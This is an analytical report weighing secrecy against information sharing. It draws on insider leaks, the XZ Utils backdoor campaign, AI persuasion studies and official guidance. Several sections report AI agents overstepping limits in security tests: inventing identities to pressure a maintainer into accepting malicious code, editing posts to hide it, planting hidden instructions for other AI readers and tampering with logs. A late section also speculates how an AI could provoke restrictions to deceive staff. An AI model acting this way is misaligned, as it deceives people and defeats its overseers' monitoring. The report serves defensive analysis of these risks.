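Manning, Snowden and Teixeira took information out of organisations that trusted them. An adversary may instead want to insert something, such as a false report or harmful software. Wide membership makes this easier because the adversary has more people to approach, can more easily join under a false name, and can post false material where everyone will read it.

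Suppose each person an impostor approaches has a 1% chance of doing what the impostor asks. With ten people, the chance that at least one gives in is about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). With 500 it is over 99%. But if each person also has a 5% chance of reporting the approach, and one report is enough to warn everybody else, an impostor who approaches members one at a time has at most about a 17% chance of succeeding before anyone reports, however large the group. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on a report reaching the others in time. An impostor who writes to all 500 on the same morning regains most of the advantage of a large group, and an AI system can easily do that.

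### Two years of helpful work

Open-source projects are about as open as a group can be, since anyone may read the code and propose changes. One of them, XZ Utils, is a set of free tools for compressing files that many versions of the Linux operating system include. In 2021 Lasse Collin was running it more or less alone as an unpaid hobby, and its chat channel had around ten active members, according to *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025). XZ Utils mattered because several versions of Linux had linked it indirectly to OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to distant servers.

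In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless improvement. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what followed from the project's emails. By April 2022 Collin had accepted four of Tan's changes, but someone posting as Jigar Kumar began complaining that another change was taking too long. In June Kumar wrote that Collin had lost interest and that the project needed a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Someone posting as Dennis Ens said they were sorry to hear this and asked why he didn't hand over part of the work. By the end of June Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

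The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. They were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Tan more control.

By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly. Tan also set up, and therefore controlled, the project's new home on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Przymus and Durieux found that most of Tan's contributions were to documentation and translations, which attract little scrutiny. In February 2024, after more than two years of contributing, Tan published a release with a hidden backdoor. It would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on an affected server without logging in. Only eight of Tan's recorded changes were malicious.

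Collin judged Tan by the work and never had to vet Tan as an agency clears its staff. Work is usually good evidence, and Tan's was good. According to Przymus and Durieux, Tan's record is hard to tell from that of a keen and skilled volunteer, even in hindsight. A record of good conduct is therefore weak protection against an adversary, whether a person or an AI system, that is prepared to behave well for two years.

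### What an outsider could see

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, had no role in XZ Utils and wrote that he was not a security researcher. He noticed that logins on some test installations of Linux were using too much processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He traced the delay to XZ Utils, found the hidden code and reported it on 28 March, 33 days after the first bad release. Debian, one of the affected versions of Linux, withdrew the release the same day.

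By then the backdoor had mostly reached test versions, and according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, the developers had apparently caught it before anyone could use it.

Freund did not need permission to read the code, and nobody had to decide whether a database developer had a need to know. A customer who noticed the same delay in a company's closed product could only have complained to the company. Participants at a software security meeting, summarised in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), similarly said that buyers of closed software have to trust the vendor, while users of open software trust the code and the process that produced it.

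But detection also owed a lot to luck, since a tidier backdoor might not have slowed the logins. Tan had also put the harmful parts where readers were least likely to look. One essential piece was only in the packaged release, not in the public code, and the rest was in files that looked like test data. Some of Tan's early help had reached Collin outside the public mailing list. The LWN commenter helsleym (2024) pointed out in *A backdoor in xz* that this made Tan's activities harder to audit.

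The project was open, but hardly anyone was watching it. Collin heard mostly from strangers who wanted him to hand it over, and few other people were there to question them. After the attack was discovered, 322 people took part in the project, only five of whom had been active during the attack's final phase. One long-standing contributor became a second maintainer. If a few of these people had arrived in 2022, the pressure on Collin might have looked as odd then as it does now.

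The case also shows the difference between permission to read and permission to change, which the argument over need to know tends to treat as one. Freund used the right to read, which everyone had, while Tan needed the right to change and publish the software, which Collin had given to one other person. An organisation can therefore let many people read its material but few change it. Collin had kept some control. His statement on the project's site, Tukaani, says that only he could reach the main website and the original copy of the code, while Tan had access only to what was on GitHub. Collin was able to move the project back to its old address.

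### Agents under false names

In July 2026 AI agents tried something similar over a few days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

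In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

The agent used the same method as Kumar and Ens, but its identities, unlike Tan, had no history of useful work, so the maintainer had little reason to trust them. An agent could build up such a history, and Przymus and Durieux warned in 2025 that language models might be used to produce believable contributions with little effort. AISI's tests do not show an agent building up a history of this kind over months.

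Agents also planted hidden instructions on public pages where they expected AI coding assistants to read them. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse. Later agents found and used them, much as OpenAI's agents had used their message board before the Hugging Face attack. False material in an open channel can therefore have an effect through its AI readers, even if no person believes it.

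It is uncertain how much this applies to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve by the intended route, but in others the agent misbehaved even when it had what it needed. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden it. AISI had mixed evidence and could not say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

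Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour. It found no resulting harm. The maintainer had no connection with the tests. Another person, a member of the public who also had no connection with them, suspected that a file was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

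### How well AI systems persuade

A maintainer who refuses a clumsy approach may not refuse a better one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June, is the largest test of how persuasive AI systems are compared with skilled people. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader and then rated the proposal again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI system, and they measured every effect against a control group who chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, except ordinary members of the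 public, who could win £10.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

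The coached debaters' gap comes from a comparison within their own experiment, so it is not exactly comparable to the others. They had practised against the AI system that beat them, but their improvement over earlier results was too small to rule out chance.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to the AI system gave 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

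The AI systems seem to have won because they wrote more, and faster. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. An AI system posing as a colleague would have to write like one, so it would probably be about as persuasive as a very good human debater. A system that staff know to be an AI assistant has no such limit, so its arguments may be harder to resist.

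Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). When the researchers followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

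These results show little about people with clearances. The participants were paid survey-takers who lost nothing by changing their minds. Moving 13 points on a policy question is much less serious than handing over a file, which could end an officer's career or lead to prison. The study also didn't test specialists on their own subject. AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue beforehand (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less), but that compares members of the public with one another. Trained staff might well be harder to persuade, but the study reports averages, and an adversary approaching a large organisation needs only one person to give in.

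Hackenburg and colleagues also left open whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, which is the more relevant question for an organisation whose staff talk to the same AI system every day.

### Borrowed voices

An impostor who can pass for a senior official needs little argument to win people's cooperation. In May 2025 the FBI warned that since April someone had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages while posing as senior American officials. Many of the targets were themselves current or former officials. An impostor who gains access to one person's account can use the trusted contacts found there to target others.

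Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was among those impersonated. The impostor seemed to have obtained her phone contacts, and some recipients heard a voice like hers. Lawmakers became suspicious when the caller asked questions about President Trump that Wiles should have been able to answer, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by The Daily Wire.

In mid-June someone opened an account on the encrypted messaging service Signal in the name of Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and left voicemails for at least two, according to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. One official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*).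 The department still warned all its embassies, and noted that information shared with a third party could be exposed if an impostor compromised one of the people contacted.

The campaign was still running in December, when the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traced it back to 2023. The impostor usually opens with a subject the target knows well, then almost immediately asks to move to a private messaging app. There the impostor may ask about trade and security policy or request an introduction to someone else. The FBI's main advice is to find the supposed sender's number independently and call it.

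### When the target cannot ask anyone

That advice only works if the target is free to check. Moving to a private app takes the conversation away from colleagues and the organisation's records, and Tan's help outside the mailing list isolated Collin in a similar way. In a compartment, the rules already partly isolate the target, which helps the impostor. A person who has signed a nondisclosure agreement can't show a strange claim to an expert at the next desk who hasn't been admitted to the compartment.

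An engineer on a secret project at an AI company might get a message, apparently from the project's leader, saying that safety staff have approved switching off part of a model's monitoring. If the safety staff are outside the project, the engineer may not be allowed to ask them. If the message were posted on an open staff forum, any of the safety staff could reply that they had not approved this. The danger grows if the project's few members get most of their information from one AI agent, because a deceptive agent could give all of them the same false account.

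The evidence for this is indirect, because the targets in these cases were lawmakers and a volunteer programmer, not cleared staff inside a compartment. Compartments also have defences that an open project lacks. Their members are few and may know one another well, and the agency's register of names makes it harder for a stranger to claim membership.

A small group can still be easier to manipulate than a large one. In the earlier example, an impostor who approached 500 people one at a time succeeded about 17% of the time, because some of them would report it. Suppose a compartment has ten members who cannot check what they hear, so each has a 5% chance of giving in, and nobody reports anything. The impostor now succeeds about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). These figures are also invented, and a compartment whose members can verify a request would do much better. One way to allow that is to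 name a security officer outside the project's chain of command whom any member may call on a known number to ask whether an instruction is genuine.

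## Weighing leaks against a divided picture, with people and with AI

A rule that stops an engineer from checking a strange instruction with an outsider also stops a thief on the same project from taking much information from outside it. To judge whether the rule is worthwhile, an organisation needs to know how often leaks and failures to check occur, and how much harm each causes. The cases since 2001 provide only some of this information.

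### The cases side by side

| Case | Who had access | What the organisation missed or lost | What changed afterwards | Did the change work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 plot, 2001 | Each agency held its own files | Missed links between the hijackers | Wider sharing, searchable catalogues, a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) | Partly. Analysts could open far more by 2009 but did not always connect it |
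| Detroit plot, 2009 | CIA and NCTC analysts could open the key reports | Missed the link between a father's warning and reports of a plot | Senators asked for faster distribution and better search tools | Hard to judge, because officials keep most successes secret |
| Manning, 2010 | Several hundred thousand SIPRNet users | Lost about 250,000 cables and half a million incident reports | The Pentagon blocked disc-writing on most machines, and agencies set up insider-threat programmes | Partly. It closed one exit, but Snowden began mass downloads in 2012 |
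| Snowden, 2012–13 | NSA administrators, including contractors | Lost about 1.5 million documents | Forty security measures | Partly. Auditors found gaps in five of the seven they checked |
| CIA hacking tools, 2016 | Programmers who shared administrator passwords | Lost between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes | A task force urged strict need to know | Not publicly known |
| Teixeira, 2022–23 | Technicians with JWICS accounts | Lost hundreds of pages | Discipline for 15 people, control officers, plans for joint monitoring | Unclear |
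| XZ Utils, 2021–24 | Anyone could read the code, and two people could change it | Published a release with a hidden backdoor | A second maintainer and many more participants | Untested |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | About 1,200 agents in supposedly sealed sandboxes | Missed three warnings before agents took private code from Hugging Face | Wider monitoring and a disclosure framework | OpenAI believes so, on its own evidence |

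None of these repairs clearly worked, and some only closed the route the last thief had used. Blocking disc-writing, for example, could not stop a technician from printing documents.

An organisation cannot tell which loss to fear more by counting the rows in the table, because the counts of thefts and missed connections are both too low, and nobody knows by how much. The human thefts are listed because the files became public. A spy who quietly sells documents to a foreign government would not appear, as the CIA's task force conceded about the agency's hacking tools. A missed connection usually comes to light only when an attack follows and investigators work backwards from it.

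### A model with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented figures helps to separate the two losses. Suppose 500,000 people use one network, each can read everything on it, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking in a given year. The chance of at least one leak in the year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or about 39%, where p is each person's chance of leaking and N is the number of people. On average, the network has one leak every two years.

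The known cases make this rate look plausible, if a little high. Manning, Snowden, the CIA theft and Teixeira make four mass thefts in the fourteen years from 2010 to 2023, or one every three and a half years. The comparison is rough because they happened on different networks with different numbers of users. Of the people behind such thefts, the Congressional Research Service thought very few are foreign agents who got through vetting. It found that many more are people who take bribes, or who fall out with their superiors or with government policy.

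Suppose managers divide the network into ten equal compartments, each with 50,000 people and a tenth of the secrets. The chance of a leak somewhere is still 39%, because the same 500,000 people have access, but each leaker can take only a tenth as much. To lower the chance of a leak, managers would have to remove readers. Cutting the total from 500,000 to 50,000 would reduce it to about 4.9%.

The drawback of compartments is a divided picture. If clues to the same plot are assigned at random to ten compartments, the probability that they all land in the same one is 1/10 for two clues and 1/100 for three. Each further clue divides it by ten again.

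These figures overstate the benefit of an open network, because two clues can be in the same database without anyone noticing that they belong together, as happened at the CIA and NCTC in 2009. If analysts who can see both clues connect them only 30% of the time, opening the network raises the success rate from 3% to 30%, not from 10% to 100%.

The model has no "sweet spot" between sharing and protection of the kind James Clapper spoke of finding as Director of National Intelligence. Suppose L is the harm from losing every secret and V is the value of connecting the clues in a year's two-clue plots. A single open network then gains V and loses half of L in an average year. With k compartments, both amounts are divided by k. If V is larger than half of L, the best choice is a single open network, and if it is smaller, the best choice is as many compartments as possible. An intermediate number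 is never best, even for plots with three clues, although their value falls faster as compartments are added.

Any sweet spot must therefore come from differences that the model ignores. One is that clues aren't assigned to compartments at random. If officials can tell in advance where a clue belongs 80% of the time, two related clues end up in the same compartment about 64% of the time, even with ten compartments. Officials could often do this during the Cold War. The Congressional Research Service noted that counterterrorism depends much more than other intelligence work on piecing together scattered information, so compartments that work well for counting missiles may work poorly for finding terrorists.

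Secrets also differ in value. The name of an agent, or the fact that a code has been broken, may be more valuable than a thousand ordinary reports, and very few people need it. The practical conclusion is to lock away a small number of such secrets and open most of the rest, and both commissions of the 2000s came close to it.

### What monitoring adds

Monitoring can keep a leaker from taking every secret within reach. Suppose a thief on the open network can copy 1% of the secrets a day, and a review at the end of each day has a 5% chance of catching the theft. The thief lasts about 20 days on average and takes about 20% of the collection. Meanwhile, every analyst can still find every clue.

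The same review helps much less in a compartment, because the thief needs only ten days to copy everything within reach. The average loss falls only from 10% of the whole collection to about 8%. An organisation that already has small compartments therefore gains less from better monitoring.

Copying speed matters as much as vigilance. If nobody can copy more than half a percent of the collection a day, the average loss on the open network falls to about 10%, the same as with ten unmonitored compartments. But a thief who can copy the whole collection in an afternoon will finish before the day's review. Unattended download programs let Manning and Snowden copy at close to that speed.

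### One AI model in every compartment

The ten compartments work because the people in them are different. A clerk who turns against the organisation in one compartment has no effect on the clerks in the other nine. But if AI agents running on the same model do the work in all ten, any flaw in that model is present in every compartment.

Suppose that in any year there is a 4.9% chance that the model turns out to have a flaw that makes it leak whatever it can reach. That is the same as the chance that one of the 50,000 people in a compartment leaks. The table compares this arrangement with others. It also includes a persuader, an adversary who makes each person ten times as likely to leak. Without monitoring, the results for one year are:

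| Arrangement | Chance of losing something | Chance of losing everything | Average share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one open network | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| People, ten compartments | 39% | about 1 in 13 trillion | 4.9% |
| People, one open network, with a persuader | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| People, ten compartments, with a persuader | 99% | about 1 in 11,000 | 39% |
| Ten different AI models, one per compartment | 39% | about 1 in 13 trillion | 4.9% |
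| Two AI models, five compartments each | 9.5% | 0.24% | 4.9% |
| One AI model in all ten compartments | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

When every compartment uses the same AI model, compartments no longer limit a leak. If the model fails, the organisation loses the secrets in every compartment, just as it would if the model worked on a single open network. The compartments still keep human staff apart, so they seldom connect clues held in different ones.

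The average loss is the same, 4.9%, for ten compartments of people, ten different models and one shared model. A manager who looked only at averages might even prefer the shared model, because most years would pass without a leak. But the shared model risks a single very bad year. With secrets, one such year matters more than several mildly bad ones, because an agency that loses a tenth of its sources can rebuild with the rest.

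Real copies of a model don't all behave alike. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents running on Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of their runs, and more than half of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If half the copies act on a shared flaw, the organisation loses about five of its ten compartments in a bad year, which is better than losing all ten but much worse than losing one.

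Copies of a model can also fail together even if training introduced no flaw. A hidden instruction that fools one copy will probably fool the others, and a thief who alters the model's weights alters every copy later made from them. Agents may also leave notes for one another, as OpenAI's did. People in separate compartments can share a weakness if they all trust the same forged message, but they differ from one another far more than copies of a file do.

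The tenfold increase in p in the persuader rows is arbitrary, and the experiments on AI persuasion measured shifts in opinion, not willingness to betray an employer. The increase could come as much from more approaches as from better ones. Compartments still help a good deal against a persuader, but only if it has to win over someone in each compartment.

### Two theories of secrecy and efficiency

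Criminal groups face a similar choice, but can't rely on clearances or courts. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) presents an economic model of how widely such groups share information among their members. Wide sharing can make a group more efficient, partly by strengthening trust, but it also leaves the group more exposed to the police. The model can explain both hierarchies and sets of separate cells.

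Their account of trust suggests that sharing secrets can make betrayal less likely, whereas the calculation above assumes that sharing has no effect on p. No court will enforce a promise between two smugglers, so they need their own reasons to keep it. A smuggler who knows enough to ruin a partner has some protection against betrayal. A lawful office might gain a milder version of this benefit, because colleagues who know what each person is working on can notice when someone reads the wrong files, as a master sergeant did with Teixeira. Strict compartments remove some of that informal supervision, so they may raise p slightly while they reduce the loss from each leak.

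The theory may also fit AI agents that cooperate against their developer, who plays the role of the police. OpenAI's agents became much more capable by using their message board, but the board also gave investigators a record to read. Agents that shared less would probably have achieved less and been harder to trace. Baccara and Bar-Isaac also worked out how an outside authority should direct its detection efforts, a question that companies monitoring thousands of agents now face.

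In a blog post of 31 December 2006, reproduced in History of Information's *Wikileaks Manifesto*, WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange argued that leaks make the leaders of secretive or unjust organisations fearful and paranoid. The leaders respond by cutting internal communication. Assange called the resulting burden a "secrecy tax" and expected it to impair thinking across the organisation and loosen its hold on power. A leak could therefore weaken an organisation even if the documents themselves did little harm.

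Assange expected leaks to hurt unjust organisations more than open ones, because unjust organisations have more to hide and more opponents ready to replace them. The economist Friedman, in *Interesting Piece on Assange*, thought this ingenious but did not know whether it would work. A writer on the blog Lawyers, Guns and Money doubted that leaks would have the effect Assange wanted.

The cases support the first part of his argument, that frightened organisations close up, better than the last part, that they think worse as a result. After Manning's leak, the State Department cut SIPRNet users off from its cable database. OpenAI already had "tents" when it was developing its o1 model, and it tightened its security faster after a Chinese rival released a strong model in January 2025. In 2025 and 2026 the Director of National Intelligence's office twice stopped sending reports to Congress after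 accusing lawmakers of leaking. But nobody has measured how much worse organisations think when they close up, and the State Department went on sending out most of its cables as before. XZ Utils, which had few secrets to protect, became busier and better staffed after it was attacked.

In the illustrative model, restricting access can do far more harm than the leak that prompted it. Suppose someone leaks a handful of unimportant documents and managers respond by dividing an open network into ten compartments. The organisation loses almost no secrets to the leak, but it then misses nine out of ten of the connections it could have made between two clues.

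A capable AI adversary could try to provoke this reaction. That is an inference, because none of the cases involves an AI system attempting it. Such a system might leak something harmless, or make an honest employee appear to have done so, and wait for managers to restrict everyone's access. Staff would then have fewer chances to compare what the system had told each of them. Assange described a related aim in another passage that Lawyers, Guns and Money quoted, writing that "we can deceive or blind a conspiracy" by distorting or restricting its information.

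The tactic might easily fail. If investigators traced the leak to the AI system, managers would restrict the system before they restricted their colleagues. New compartments might also cut off some of the system's access. The system would gain most where it already worked in every compartment and the people did not.

### Ways to loosen the trade-off

**Discovery without full text.** A shared catalogue restores the most lost connections. Suppose that everyone can read a summary of every report, and that half of the summaries contain the detail that links one clue to another. An analyst who holds one clue in full can then connect it to another using only a summary that contains this detail. The chance that some analyst can connect two clues rises from 10% to about 78%, and the chance for three clues rises from 1% to about 54%. A thief still gets only a tenth of the full texts, plus the catalogue.

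The method requires authors to guess which details will matter, and a cable's subject line would seldom give enough of them. It also fails for the most valuable secrets, because no summary can mention a broken code without giving it away. An AI system that reads the entire catalogue might work out much of what the summaries omit. But the same ability would help an honest analyst, and may be the best answer yet to the problem of 2009, when staff had more reports than they could search.

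**Audit.** Suppose monitoring software catches every real leaker but also flags one innocent person in a thousand each year. With 500,000 users, it flags 500 innocent people a year, or 1,000 for every leaker if there is one leaker every two years on average. Security staff have to investigate them all, and most will have done nothing worse than work late. Mika Aalto, who runs the security company Hoxhunt, described insider threats as "needles in boxes of needles" in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

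Software could read the logs of AI agents more closely than anyone would accept for employees, since an agent has no private life to protect. But OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, so the agents under review must not be able to edit theirs. If the reviewing software runs on the same model as the agents, it may share any flaw they have and overlook what they do.

Rate limits on copying are inexpensive and don't require anyone to judge a colleague's loyalty. They would have slowed the theft of the embassy cables and the files Snowden took. They can't stop someone who takes a single page, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that a person can memorise the most sensitive facts. Some jobs involve moving files in bulk, so administrators and analysts will ask for exemptions.

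A limit on each account is also weak against agents. If each account can copy a tenth of a percent of the collection a day, one person needs almost three years to take it all, but a thousand cooperating agents need one day. The limit has to cover all copies of a model together.

**Two-person approval** would almost eliminate leaks in the model if every leak needed two people who had independently turned disloyal. In practice the second person is usually honest but busy. If that person approves one bad request in five, the yearly chance of a leak on the open network falls from 39% to about 9.5%. The rule slows all the work it covers, so organisations tend to reserve it for copying files, entering server rooms or handling model weights. It does not control what people read on their own screens.

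A persuader can also target both people, perhaps by sending each a message that seems to come from the other. Two AI agents running on the same model barely count as two approvers, so the second approval should come from a person or a different model.

**Different AI models in different compartments.** In the table, splitting the compartments between just two models cuts the chance of total loss from 4.9% to 0.24%. There is some evidence that models differ. In the AI Security Institute's tests, all the unsanctioned actions came from two of the seven models, and the other five took none in 44 runs. Those five had few runs each, so some may share the problem at a lower rate.

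Different models may still fail for the same reason. Companies use similar training methods and much of the same public text, and one company may train its model on another's answers. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into outside organisations during tests that involved the same contractor, Irregular. Having different models did not help when they shared a faulty test environment. An organisation that used different models would also have to use a weaker one in some compartments and trust several suppliers instead of one.

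**A small body that sees everything.** Suppose 50 people can read every compartment. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking in a year, the chance that any of them leaks that year is 1 in 20,000. Every clue also reaches someone who could connect it to the rest. This resembles the hierarchy in the economists' theory, with knowledge concentrated at the top.

The model makes this design look better than it is. Fifty people can't read what 500,000 write, and the staff of NCTC struggled with a much smaller share of the government's files. Outsiders would also know whom to target. If an adversary concentrates on those 50 and raises each one's yearly chance of leaking to 1%, the yearly chance of a leak is back to about 39%, and the leaker has access to everything. The members would probably use AI systems to help them read. Those systems would then see all the secrets too, so it is especially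 important that they not run on the same model as the agents in the compartments.

The remedies work best in pairs. A catalogue restores the connections that compartments break, and a limit on copying gives an audit time to catch a leak. Using different AI models helps little if they can all reach the same unprotected server. For human insiders, the catalogue and the copying limit are probably the cheapest measures to start with. For AI agents, an organisation should first find out how many of its compartments depend on the same model.

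### What official advice covers

On 9 September 2026, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published the first revision of its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide since 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* reported that the agency asks organisations to control and track access to limit both deliberate and accidental harm.

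On AI, however, the guide covers only outsiders or colleagues who use it to manipulate or deceive staff, according to SecureWorld. It doesn't treat an AI agent as a possible insider. *Insight into Insiders and IT*, a 2018 survey by Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, quotes several older definitions that also limit insiders to people with legitimate access. One exception, from 2005, defined an insider as "a trusted entity" with the power to break a security rule, which also fits an AI agent.

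Several security executives told SecureWorld that this gap was now urgent. Their companies sell products for managing access, so they have a commercial interest, but some evidence supports them. *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, a FedScoop article by Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, cites a bulletin from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which found that 44% of the organisations surveyed had little or no view of what their AI agents were doing. Auditing is not yet a remedy for those organisations.

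A month later, NIST (the federal standards institute), NSA and CISA issued advice on the agents themselves. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which the American government calls "super intelligence". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should give each agent the least access it needs, send its network traffic through a monitored gateway and prepare ways to shut it down quickly. They should also expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

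That last assumption is more realistic than the one behind most sandboxes of early 2026. The agencies also defined a "near-miss", an event that could easily have become an incident. The definition would probably have covered the message board that OpenAI's staff found in May, before the agents had any known victim.

Limiting each agent's access reduces the harm that one agent can do, but copies of the same model can still fail together. The agencies count an agent's action as an incident only if nobody, including an adversary, instructed it. If an agent leaks files because a stranger hid a command on a web page, the leak therefore falls mainly under ordinary cybersecurity rules, although the owner of the files loses just as much. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, also objected that the guidance leaves the victims of such incidents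 dangerously exposed.

According to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026), CISA reported intrusions by AI agents across government and critical infrastructure on 3 December 2026. It called for tighter access controls and for authorisation in advance, presumably so that responders can cut off an agent without first finding a manager to approve it. Such authority would not have helped at OpenAI in June 2026, because the people on call saw no need to stop the test.
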